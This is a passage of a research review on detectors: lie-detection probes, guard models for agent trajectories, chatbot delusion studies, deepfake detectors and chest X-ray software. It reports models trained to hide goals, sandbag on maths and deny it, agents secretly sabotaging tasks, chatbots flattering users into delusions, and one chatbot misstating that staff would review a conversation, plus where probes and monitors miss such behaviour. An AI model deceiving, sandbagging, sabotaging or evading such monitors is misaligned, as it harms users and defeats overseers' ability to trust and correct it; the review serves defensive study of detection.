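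The wording of the replies may also affect the results. In the Llama 3.3 70B version of this dataset, Al Zami and colleagues found that 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge, without reading any activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916. A probe's score on this dataset may therefore depend on how it reacts to "I do not know". Scores also varied widely by layer, with one probe recipe scoring 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40.

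To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." They had first found a direction for knowing the answer by running questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer through the model, each followed by the same scripted denial, and taking the difference between the average activations. This direction separated the lies from the honest replies with an AUROC of 0.793, which is modest but better than chance, since only 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733. The result also held on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but it failed on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies. The lies and honest replies answered different questions, so the direction may reflect some other difference between the questions.

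Moustafa and colleagues also varied the lies used for training. At the shallower layer, training on exaggerations gave the best results on claims to be human or an AI, fabrications on the hazardous multiple-choice questions, and omissions on denials of hazardous knowledge. The order changed at the deeper layer. Training on all three types together did not give the best result on any dataset. But they used only 1,000 examples from their collection of lies and did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a much larger mixture could do.

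### Models trained to lie

Most of this evidence comes from models that had instructions or pressure to lie. The greater worry for safety is a model that acquires a hidden goal in training and then denies it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared the two situations in a study at the UK's AI Security Institute. They tested four detectors:

- The Apollo probe, a 2025 design that learns from honest and deceptive instructions and reads activations during the reply.
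- Their own Did-You-Lie probe, which reads activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie in the last message?"
- A classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in answer to 50 unrelated questions.
- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the reply and the model's written reasoning.

For the first test, they instructed 31 models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie or be honest about trivia the models knew. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

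The second test used 13 models trained to behave in a hidden way and deny it. One group invented citations when answering questions about AI safety, another secretly used the user's gender, and another underperformed on maths questions in English. The table compares the median results on these models with results on their base models when those were told to lie.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
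|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Reporting both measures helps distinguish a badly placed threshold from a loss of ranking ability. The two probes rank the trained lies equally well, so the Apollo probe's lower balanced accuracy must come from where its threshold falls. Both probes also lost ranking ability, which a new threshold cannot restore. Thresholds can be wrong even in familiar tests. Cooney and colleagues found that the original Apollo code set its threshold incorrectly, and correcting it lowered the share of lies caught in a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

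They then put the gender secret in written instructions to a model that had not been fine-tuned. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still had a balanced accuracy of about chance, so they seem to fail on this style of lie in general. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests that its lower accuracy on the fine-tuned models comes from the fine-tuning.

The judge that reads the model's reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Part of this advantage comes from how the researchers built the test. They included only conversations in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, which are the easiest cases for this judge. The test therefore excluded any model that also concealed its goal in its reasoning.

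Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope, which they consider plausible, is that a detector gives auditors one more useful clue, even if it detects general misbehaviour rather than lying itself. The strong hope, which they consider far from achievable, is that a detector can support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has this goal" with at least 95% confidence.

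Suppose an auditor thinks there is an even chance that a model is hiding a goal, and a detector is right 65% of the time on both lying and honest models. If the detector raises no flag, the chance of a hidden goal is still 35%. The detector would have to be right 95% of the time to lower that chance to 5%.

### Is the test model really lying?

A model that has learned to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Fine-tuning might have changed the belief or taught the model to produce the sentence by reflex. In either case, a lie detector that doesn't flag the sentence is right, but a test that labels every such sentence a lie would count this as a miss. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available models trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

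They tested whether a model used its secret in new situations, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar can depend on the speaker's gender. An earlier model that was supposed to believe the user was female still assumed a male user 23% of the time. Their two pairs of gender models used the right gender in 60% and 78% of cases on average. A model can complete some of these tasks without using the secret, so even a firm belief would not produce a score of 100%.

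Ordinary labelling errors add to the problem. In the hazardous multiple-choice part of Liars' Bench, an automated check of the Llama responses disagreed with the answer marked correct in 34% of the samples labelled as lies. Some of those samples may therefore contain no false statement, which may partly explain the low scores in that row of the earlier table.

Checking beliefs is also circular. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers need a method that reveals the belief, which is already a kind of lie detector. Their tests can therefore include only lies that are detectable in at least one setting, and may leave out the most dangerous ones.

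### Probes trained on many more lies

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report the strongest results for probes so far. They collected 163,016 conversations in 28 families, including deception games, lies under pressure and false reports about tool use. Nearly all the lies contradict something in the conversation or a well-known fact, so the labels do not depend on guesses about a particular model's beliefs. They also built probes that combine activations from several layers and many tokens. To score a statement, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

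These probes transferred well to AI agents that carried out a secret task alongside the user's task. In one scenario, an agent paid the user's friends and also sent $5,000 to a stranger. On one benchmark, probes caught 66% to 92% of the steps after the sabotage began, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The best text monitor for each agent caught 42% to 76% of such steps.

Two features of the test may favour the probes. The agents were given written instructions to carry out the secret task, which could have affected their activations, and the text monitors did not have access to those instructions. But a probe that responded only to the instructions would have raised false alarms on the harmless steps before the sabotage. The researchers also set each threshold using harmless steps from the test itself, which an operator facing a new situation could not do.

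Another test applied probes to Chinese models' answers to politically sensitive questions, where the conversation alone may not reveal what the model believes. It set the detection thresholds in advance, using honest training examples. On four Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters, two probe designs caught 86% to 100% of the deceptive answers and flagged at most 4% of the honest ones. The test left out the 81% to 92% of answers that a judge had not rated clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, so the probes would probably do worse if borderline cases were included.

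Sabotage detection kept improving with more training data, with no sign of levelling off at 153,000 examples. But every sample contained equal numbers from all 28 families, so the experiment measured the effect of quantity, not variety. Training mixtures gave disappointing results in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, and the difference could come from the amount of data, the range of lies, the probe design or the models probed.

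Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie, plus one of their own. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models. This is a large improvement on the earlier probes, but the model's own probabilities for admitting or denying a lie did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the most flexible probe. The large collection of lies therefore gave no clear advantage on this test.

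Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. When the model denied doing this to a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate. When it denied it to a user on the free tier, where the hidden behaviour is switched off, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one that does not believe it has the goal. An auditor who questioned only that persona could miss the behaviour.

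The probe did worst on the model that underperforms at maths, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe was working properly and that the model may not believe it has the hidden behaviour unless something in the conversation brings it up. When they added an example of the behaviour, AUROC rose to 0.93. But Cooney and colleagues found that the maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, and the test used only denials that followed reasoning about the secret. Either that reasoning does not reliably reflect what the model believes, or the probe missed real lies. The experiments so far are not enough to tell which.

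## What do detectors miss when the harm lies in a sequence of actions or messages?

Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's file server. Its job allows it to make a new backup, delete all existing backups, and wipe the server before a reinstallation. If it deletes the old backups, makes a new one, and then wipes the server, the company keeps its files. If it makes the new backup before deleting all the backups and wiping the server, the company loses its files.

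The harmful and harmless runs consist of the same three permitted tool calls in a different order. A detector that reads one call at a time gives each call the same score in both runs. Whether it takes the highest score or adds them up, it must flag both runs or neither. More training data cannot change this, because the detector still doesn't see the order. To flag only the harmful run, it has to judge the wipe in light of the calls that came before it.

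Many guard models judge only the last message. The standard instructions for Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard include the conversation but ask for a verdict on that message alone. In the harmful run, it might be "The server is ready for reinstallation", which is safe under any content policy.

### Guard models on agent trajectories

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested guard models on agent trajectories twice, in *AgentDoG* (January 2026) and in *ATBench* (April 2026), a larger study by Li, Luo and colleagues. Both classify risks by where they came from (eight categories), what the agent did wrong (14) and what harm resulted (ten). Older lists often put "prompt injection" next to "unauthorized access", although the first is a source of risk and the second can result from it.

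One case in *AgentDoG* shows why it separates the source of a risk, the failure and the harm. A user asked an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The contact search returned a coworker, a classmate and a gym trainer, all with that name, and the agent paid the coworker without asking which one the user meant. The source of the risk is the agent's own reasoning, the failure is an unconfirmed action, and the harm is financial. The payment call by itself looks like what the user requested, and a content taxonomy has no category for guessing the recipient.

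The January test set has 500 trajectories, half of them unsafe, with an average of nine turns. The April set has 1,000, of which 497 are unsafe. Its trajectories have about the same number of turns, but their average length rose from about 1,500 tokens to 4,000. Language models generated both sets, and people checked some of the labels in the first and all of them in the second. Some April trajectories have a delayed trigger, in which an early stage sets up something harmless, such as a permission, and a later stage misuses it.

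The table gives recall and false-positive rates in per cent. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published recall and precision.

| Model | Built for | Recall, January | False positives, January | Recall, April | False positives, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Content moderation | 6.8 | 0 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Content moderation | 16.4 | 0 | 30.9 | 17 |
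| Qwen3Guard | Content moderation | 10.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| ShieldAgent | Agents | 58.4 | 6 | 81.4 | 58 |
| AgentDoG 4B | Agents | 95.6 | 10 | 88.9 | 61 |
| Qwen3 4B (AgentDoG's base model) | General use | 52.8 | 30 | 15.3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | General use | 97.6 | 18 | 79.3 | 41 |

The three content guards missed most of the unsafe trajectories in both tests. Another content guard, PolyGuard, caught 87.6% of the unsafe trajectories in January, but it also flagged 40% of the safe ones.

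These figures probably understate what the content guards can recognise. The researchers used each guard's own instructions, so a correct verdict on a harmless last message counts as a miss if an earlier step was unsafe. The scores therefore combine two failures: not checking the earlier steps, and having no category for what happened in them. Running the same guards on every step would help separate the two, but neither study reports doing this.

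Small subsets of the April data give some indication of how length affects detection. Llama Guard 4 detected 33.5% of unsafe trajectories overall, but was right on only 10% of those with long contexts and delayed triggers. For GPT-5.4, the corresponding figures were 84.6% and 96%, so a delayed trigger is not inherently hard to detect. On trajectories containing long web pages, GPT-5.4 and AgentDoG were always right, while ShieldAgent was always wrong, possibly because the pages were too long for it to process.

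In the January test, AgentDoG had much higher recall than its base model and fewer false alarms, so training on trajectories clearly helped. In the April test, its recall was still high, but it flagged about 61% of the safe trajectories. An operator could hardly use it with that many false alarms. Both tests favour AgentDoG because the laboratory that built them also generated its training data, with a similar pipeline and the same taxonomy. However, the January test used tools that did not appear in training.

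Identifying what made a trajectory unsafe was harder than detecting that it was unsafe. In April, AgentDoG identified the right source for 46.8% of unsafe trajectories and the right failure for 16.5%. On a sample of 50, human annotators matched the final label for source 84.7% of the time and for failure 67.3% of the time. Li and colleagues separately examined psychological and emotional harm, and none of the four models they compared identified it correctly in more than 16% of cases.

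### Required actions that never happen

Some runs are harmful because of something the agent failed to do, not because of its actions or their order. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls these missing steps unfulfilled obligations. In one of its cases, an agent added a "Remember me" option to the login page of a backup program. The feature worked and passed its tests, but the agent never wrote the server-side check that rejects expired sessions, so anyone with an old session cookie could still get in.

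Such omissions were common in SusVibes, a test of whether coding agents write secure software. Among working solutions by the model GLM-5.3, 80.8% failed the security tests. GPT-5.6-Sol labelled the causes and found a forbidden action in 30.0% of the working solutions and an unfulfilled obligation in 56.9%, with some overlap. A guard that caught every forbidden action would have flagged only 37% of the insecure solutions (30.0/80.8). The figure for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is 44%.

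The researchers then built a test from real agent runs on programming and command-line tasks. In 120 of the runs, the agent left a total of 339 obligations undone, and in another 120 it left none. They asked 14 existing models to list what was missing, and trained their own model, ObligationGuard, on 40,000 synthetic examples. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

| Model | Missing actions identified | Incomplete runs flagged | Complete runs wrongly flagged |
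|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.0 | 93.3 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 47.8 | 90.8 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-8B (ObligationGuard's base model) | 15.3 | 65.0 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 5.6 | 29.2 | 16.7 |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 1.8 | 26.7 | 17.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ObligationGuard | 57.5 | 85.8 | 10.8 |

Listing missing actions is an unfamiliar task for the guards, so their low scores in the first column partly reflect the format. The other two columns require only that a model list something when an action is missing and nothing when the run is complete. AgentDoG 1.5 still flagged incomplete runs only slightly more often than complete ones, although it was built to judge whole trajectories. Claude Opus 4.8 has a balanced accuracy of 86% on this simpler task, close to ObligationGuard's 88%. ObligationGuard's main advantage is that it produces fuller lists, but these were exactly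 right for only 21.7% of the incomplete runs.

Obligations that arise early are easier to miss. Across five general-purpose models, average recall was 42.8% when at most four actions followed the earliest obligation and 25.5% when more than 16 did. Recall also fell from 58.3% with one obligation to 23.6% with five. The two effects may overlap, since a run with five obligations is likely to have one that arose early.

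In a trial, the researchers gave each guard's list to a coding agent just before it finished a task. Without a list, 12 of the agent's 186 solutions worked and passed the security tests. With ObligationGuard's list, 28 did, and another 22 worked but were still insecure. GPT-5.6-Sol helped select the test cases, drafted their labels and wrote the training data, so ObligationGuard may have learned some of that model's tendencies. Two software engineers corrected the labels, and the trial's security tests did not depend on those labels.

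### Conversations that reinforce delusions

Chatbots can also do harm over many messages, by encouraging a user's false beliefs. This danger became prominent in 2025, after developers had written many of the taxonomies in current use, such as Llama Guard's six categories from 2023. In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% would be about 560,000 people. In December 2025, 42 US state attorneys general asked chatbot developers for safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

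For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages. One user was told that an idea was the sort that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP". After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on more than twice as long as it otherwise would have.

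Few of these messages belong in a standard safety category. The study confirmed 69 user messages with thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 with thoughts of violence, so a perfect detector of both would have flagged at most 151 user messages. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) counted 87,499 messages endorsing a delusion in nearly the same set of logs. These messages made up 22% of the total, and chatbots wrote about two-thirds of them. Even taxonomies that mention psychological harm may not help much. ATBench's definition lists harassment, intimidation and disturbing content, but many of the chatbots' messages were warm and flattering.

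Mehta and colleagues also modelled how delusions persist. In their model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and the effect decays exponentially:

effect after n turns = β × 0.5^(n/h)

Here β is the initial strength of the influence, measured as an increase in the log-odds of another delusional message, and h is the influence's half-life, counted in turns taken by whoever is being influenced. The table's last column gives the average influence that had built up at any point in the logs.

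| Influence | β | Half-life, h | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message affects the chatbot strongly at first, but the effect falls from 5.68 to 0.06 after three turns. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages falls only from 1.25 to 0.55 over the same three turns, so the effects of successive messages add up. If the chatbot endorses the delusion in every message and each one adds the same amount, the total approaches about four times the effect of a single message. A detector that scores each message separately would miss this build-up, because it would give the tenth endorsement the same score as an identical first one.

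The model fits the logs much better when it includes the chatbot's influence on the user. This supports a feedback loop but does not prove one, because something else, such as a worsening illness, could affect what both the user and the chatbot say. The sample is also just 19 people with severe experiences.

No published test seems to have run a standard guard model such as Llama Guard on transcripts like these. In the closest test, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran open-source classifiers from OpenAI and MIT on the transcript of one user, Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had persuaded that he had made mathematical breakthroughs. Adler told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI already had classifiers that could detect some of the chatbot's behaviour. Those tools were made to study how chatbots affect users emotionally, so his test shows little about filters for weapons or hate. Brooks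 could not find out whether any detector had flagged his conversation. According to Futurism, ChatGPT told him that his complaints had triggered a moderation flag and that staff would review the conversation, but it could not request a review or know about flags.

*DelusionEval* (2026) tested chatbots rather than detectors. It was based on transcripts from 18 users and found no steady improvement in newer or larger models.

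### A longer window or a new category

Developers can let a detector read more of the sequence, or they can add a category and examples of it. A longer window can be enough when the detector's categories already cover the harm and the evidence is spread over several steps. For example, a detector that covers privacy could catch the theft of a customer file in three ordinary-looking steps if it read all three. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) gave guards full transcripts of conversations in which risk accumulates. On synthetic conversations, Llama Guard 3 1B and a small Qwen3Guard both had an AUROC of about 1.0. On conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997 but Llama Guard fell to 0.695, so access to the whole conversation does not guarantee accurate detection.

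Even strong models do worse when the evidence is spread out. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) placed signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse in an ordinary 21-turn conversation, either close together or spread out. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 responded adequately in 68–97% of conversations when the signs were close together and 59–87% when they were spread out. The study tested chatbots replying to a user rather than detectors, but a detector built from a similar model may have the same weakness.

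Reading more of the conversation does not help a detector catch a harm it has no category for. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a classifier that reads all the previous turns but sorts messages only into safe, self-harm and harm to others. A user's calm claim that the chatbot has become conscious would fit neither harmful category.

Adding new categories can take little computing once the data exist. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a guard from Ant Group to which developers can add a category by training a small extra classifier on top of the unchanged model. Going from five classifiers to 50,000 added only nine milliseconds to its response time. But the guard is designed to judge one query or one response at a time, and it covers 8 of the 17 threats to AI agents listed by the security organisation OWASP. Its developers also excluded risks that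 need more context to judge from their test data, so the guard's scores don't measure how many of those risks it misses.

Adding a category for delusions might help a good deal even if the detector sees only a few messages at a time. The language model that labelled the chat logs saw only each message and the three before it, yet it found 82% of the chatbot messages that human raters considered delusional. A detector with such a short window would still have trouble with conversations that began as role-play and gradually turned into belief, because it needs the earlier messages to notice the change. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) combined a new category with a longer window for a related harm, unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. The researchers instructed a general-purpose model to look for this attachment and gave it the whole preceding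 dialogue at every turn, which required no new training data.

Catching a missing obligation also requires both remedies, because the detector must see the whole run to know that a step never happened and must have learned which steps are necessary. Feng and colleagues' training examples taught the detector which steps to look for, raising recall from 15.3% to 57.5%. To catch the payment to the wrong Zhang Wei, the detector likewise needs the search results and a rule against guessing.

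Both remedies have drawbacks. If a detector rereads the entire conversation at every turn, the amount of text it processes grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. For 21 turns of equal length, it reads 231 turns' worth of text, 11 times as much as a detector that reads each turn once. Reusing earlier computations reduces this processing. Keeping a running score does too, but it depends on recognising the individual messages.

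Data for a new harm may also be scarce or hard to label. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) relied on 185 self-selected accounts because no surveillance data existed on the severe harms described in them. In the chat logs, human raters agreed only moderately on which messages endorsed a delusion. About a third of the user messages that the language model labelled as delusional were not delusional according to the majority of raters. Mehta and colleagues warn against using their labelling system for automated enforcement, partly because it may mistake religious or fictional statements for delusions.

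## What have deepfake detectors and chest X-ray software shown about unfamiliar cases?

Tests of guard models often change the topic, wording and rules at once. Research on deepfakes and chest X-rays separates two kinds of change more cleanly. A deepfake detector's task of spotting fabricated pictures or videos stays the same even as new programs for making them keep appearing. Chest X-ray software always receives the same sort of image, but the patient may have a condition that is not on the software's list.

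### Generator traces

Most deepfake detectors learn to recognize the traces that image generators leave in their output. A generator makes every picture with the same series of calculations, which produces regular pixel patterns that are often too faint for people to notice. Face-swapping programs can also leave a seam where they blend the new face into the original frame.

Image generators built in similar ways tend to leave similar traces. Many are either GANs or diffusion models. In a GAN (generative adversarial network), one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Pontorno, Litrico and colleagues (2026), in *μFlow*, trained an existing detector, D³, on real photographs and on faces from closed-source diffusion models. It was 98.6% accurate on faces from open-source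 diffusion models but only 75.1% accurate on faces from GANs.

### Tests with unfamiliar generators

A common test leaves one generator out of the training data and then scores the detector on that generator's images. Tomczyk, Aghasanli and Angelov (2026), in *UniGADD*, did this for each of 16 generators in turn, then left out up to 13 at once. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent. The second column shows the results from leaving out one generator at a time.

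| Detector | Familiar generators | One left out | 13 left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on DINOv2 | 90.3 | 53.8 | 49.0 |
| Cozzolino detector (2024) | 80.2 | 59.8 | 55.9 |
| DIRE (2023) | 88.6 | 70.8 | 67.7 |
| UniFD (2023) | 91.7 | 73.6 | 55.9 |
| UniGADD | 94.3 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Every detector did worse on unfamiliar generators. The performance of the linear classifier, which uses the output of a general-purpose image model called DINOv2, fell almost to chance. When it recognised about 90% of the real images, it caught fewer than one in five of the new fakes.

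UniGADD's scores fell less. It sorts the real training images into groups and pulls each group closer together, which leaves less room for a new fake to pass as real. Its lowest score, 74.3%, was on Stable Diffusion 1.4, even though the closely related version 1.5 was in its training data. The scores depend heavily on which generators the researchers leave out. UniFD reached 86.8% with three left out, well above its average with one left out, so small gaps between detectors are weak evidence that one is better than another.

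Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Talking-Bench*, tested 17 detectors on talking-head videos, in which a program animates a still photograph to match a sound recording. Most of the detectors had been trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. Without retraining, 15 of the 17 had an AUROC below 0.72, and the best reached 0.81. A detector called TALL had the highest accuracy, 88.5%, but the lowest AUROC, 0.36. The benchmark has eight fakes for every real video, so a detector that flagged every video would be 88.9% accurate.

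Wu and colleagues chose four detectors for further study, and all four had an AUROC above 0.99 after retraining on the benchmark. They then trained these detectors on seven generators and tested them on the eighth. Adapter, which builds on the pretrained image model CLIP, caught more than 85% of the fakes at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, except when the missing generator was Float. Float uses flow matching, which none of the other seven use. Detectors trained on a single generator generally did much worse on the other seven, although Adapter still reached 81.3% after training on Float alone.

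These scores may overstate how well the detectors recognise fakes. The real and fake videos in the benchmark show different people, and all the fake faces come from one collection of photographs, so a detector can learn to recognise where a face came from. To check for this, Wu and colleagues made fakes of people in some of the real videos, using the same sound recordings. On one set of these pairs, the AUROC of the Xception detector fell from 0.9998 to 0.46, and the other three detectors scored between 0.42 and 0.55. New recordings of 126 volunteers gave similar results. This shortcut could also have helped the detectors in the test with a missing generator, because all eight generators animated photographs from the same collection.

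### Does the recognition of real video transfer?

In April 2026, Ahmad, Zhang and Mao reported in *Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints* that their detector's ability to recognise real video carried over to new datasets, but its ability to recognise fakes did not. They had trained it on fakes from three programs and taught it to name the program that made each one, hoping it would learn the traces of manipulation and ignore accidental features of the dataset. Its balanced accuracy was 99.7% on familiar material. The table shows its results on other datasets.

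| Test data | Real videos recognised | Fakes caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepfakeTIMIT, higher quality | 99.1% | 7.2% | 0.573 |
| DeepfakeTIMIT, lower quality | 99.1% | 34.1% | 0.725 |
| DFDM, lossless | 99.2% | 1.3% | 0.496 |
| DFDM, lightly compressed | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.496 |
| DFDM, more compressed | 92.3% | 9.0% | 0.496 |
| LAV-DF, only the picture altered | 63.2% | 42.8% | 0.516 |

The high figures for real videos are weak evidence that the detector recognises them. An AUROC of about 0.5 means it ranks fakes no higher than real videos, so on most of these datasets it was probably labelling nearly everything real. "Real" seems to be its default label, like "safe" in a guard model, although it labelled nearly everything fake on the lightly compressed DFDM videos. The training data also included real clips from DeepfakeTIMIT, so the real videos in the first two rows came from a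 familiar source.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute the failure on new fakes to the problem itself, not to their detector. But their detector was at a disadvantage on the DFDM dataset because it compares sound with picture, and those videos are silent. Other detectors have done far better on DFDM.

### Fakes in circulation

Deepfake-Eval-2024 was an early large test on fakes that people had shared on social media. As Miyachi and Uys recount in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), the AUROC of leading open-source detectors was 45–50% lower on this test than on academic benchmarks, and no commercial product reached 90% accuracy. On images, the best open-source detectors had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.90 for the best commercial ones. On video, the scores were 0.63 and 0.79.

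Results have since improved somewhat. An April 2026 detector from BitMind, the company Miyachi and Uys work for, scored 0.915 on the same images and 0.822 on the videos. However, at a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught only 24% of the fake videos. BitMind's training data extend well past 2024, so they probably include fakes from many of the same generators.

The company keeps its data current through an ongoing competition that rewards some participants for fakes the current detectors miss and others for better detectors. Miyachi and Uys tested successive versions on material from generators missing from an early version's training data. AUROC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 on images and from 0.864 to 0.936 on video. New data help mainly by reducing the number of unfamiliar generators, and they do not guarantee good results on older fakes. The image model scored 0.811 on FaceForensics++ and 0.674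 on faces from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, another collection from 2019.

### Detectors that do transfer

Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, trained a detector only on FaceForensics++ and tested it on 14 other datasets released between 2019 and 2025. Three versions, built from different pretrained image models, had average AUROCs between 0.912 and 0.916. On DFDM, where Ahmad and colleagues' detector did no better than chance, the three versions scored between 0.983 and 0.998. They scored lowest on DeepSpeak v2, from 2025, with AUROCs between 0.777 and 0.794.

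The team used clips from four of the 14 datasets to tune the training, which could have raised the scores on those four. But the CLIP-based version averaged 0.931 on the other ten, so the tuning does not explain the overall result.

Part of the success comes from adjusting just 0.03% of the pretrained model's parameters. A simple classifier on top of an unchanged model averaged only 0.71 to 0.76. Retraining the whole model quickly led to overfitting, meaning it learned details of the training set that did not carry over to other data.

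Yermakov and colleagues also tested whether pairing real and fake videos in the training data affects performance. In a paired training set, each fake is an altered copy of a real video in the same set, so the two share a background and differ mainly in the manipulation. In an unpaired set, the fakes are made from other videos. The team built 20 training sets of each kind, with equal numbers of real and fake videos. Detectors trained on unpaired sets overfitted faster and did worse on validation clips from other datasets. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' findings, and both results look like shortcut learning.

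Newer training data did not always help. A version of the detector trained only on DeepSpeak v2 did well on that dataset's own test but poorly on several older datasets. Training on FaceForensics++ transferred better, which Yermakov and colleagues attribute to the variety of manipulations in it, although it covers only four generators and DeepSpeak v2 covers six.

Pontorno and colleagues trained μFlow without any fakes. Their method has four steps:

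1. Average 500 randomly chosen photographs of real faces, and repeat this many times. Details of individual faces largely cancel out.
2. Run the averaged pictures through a pretrained image model and record where its outputs lie.
3. Train a second network to map single real photographs into that same region.
4. Flag any photograph that the network maps too far outside the region.

μFlow averaged 94.7% accuracy on images from 19 generators, with 90.3% on GANs and about 97% on diffusion models. The real photographs in the test came from a different collection than the training photographs, so the detector was not simply flagging every unfamiliar source as fake.

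Training only on real images does not by itself explain this result. Six other detectors trained without images from actual generators averaged between 57.4% and 83.0% on the same test. When Pontorno and colleagues replaced the region from averaged faces with a standard bell-shaped distribution, μFlow's accuracy fell to 59.9%. So far, the method works only on faces.

UniGADD, μFlow and Yermakov and colleagues' detector all start from a model pretrained on a broad range of images and leave all or nearly all of it unchanged. Each also limits its reliance on accidental differences between the real and fake training images. UniGADD tightens the groups of real images, Yermakov and colleagues use paired videos, and μFlow has no training fakes, so it can't learn their peculiarities. Pretraining alone was not enough, since simple classifiers built on the same kind of pretrained model did poorly.

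These detectors also benefit from a fixed definition of a fake. The definition covers pictures from new generators as well as old ones, so an unusual departure from real photographs is useful evidence that a picture is fake. Chest X-ray software has a different task when the new case is a disease it wasn't trained to report.

### Chest X-rays with findings outside the list

In *Real-world testing of an artificial intelligence algorithm* (2024), Miró Catalina, Vidal-Alaball and colleagues tested the program ChestEye on patients from a primary-care centre in Catalonia. Its maker, Oxipit, had trained it on more than 300,000 images to report 75 conditions, which are meant to cover 90% of diagnoses. The researchers compared its output with radiologists' reports on 278 X-rays, 144 of which were normal.

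Averaged over the conditions, accuracy was 0.95, sensitivity was 0.48 and specificity was 0.98. Sensitivity is the medical term for recall, and specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate. Accuracy is high because almost all the X-rays, including the 144 normal ones, are negative for any one condition. The earlier example of 1,000 messages had high accuracy for the same reason.

The table shows this for four conditions, with counts calculated from the published rates. The last column gives the accuracy of a program that never reports the condition.

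| Condition | Cases | Found | False alarms | Accuracy | Accuracy if never reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged aorta | 14 | 1 | 0 | 95.3% | 95.0% |
| Emphysema | 20 | 2 | 1 | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces in the lung) | 30 | 15 | 13 | 89.9% | 89.2% |
| Nodule | 3 | 0 | 37 | 85.6% | 98.9% |

ChestEye missed 13 of the 14 enlarged aortas but was still 95% accurate on that condition. It also missed all three nodules and reported 37 others that the radiologists did not, usually because it mistook the areola for a nodule.

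On the simpler task of telling normal images from abnormal ones, the software's accuracy was 0.70, because normal images made up only about half of the sample. It labelled 203 images as normal, but the published rates imply that 71 of these (35%) had at least one finding in the radiologist's report.

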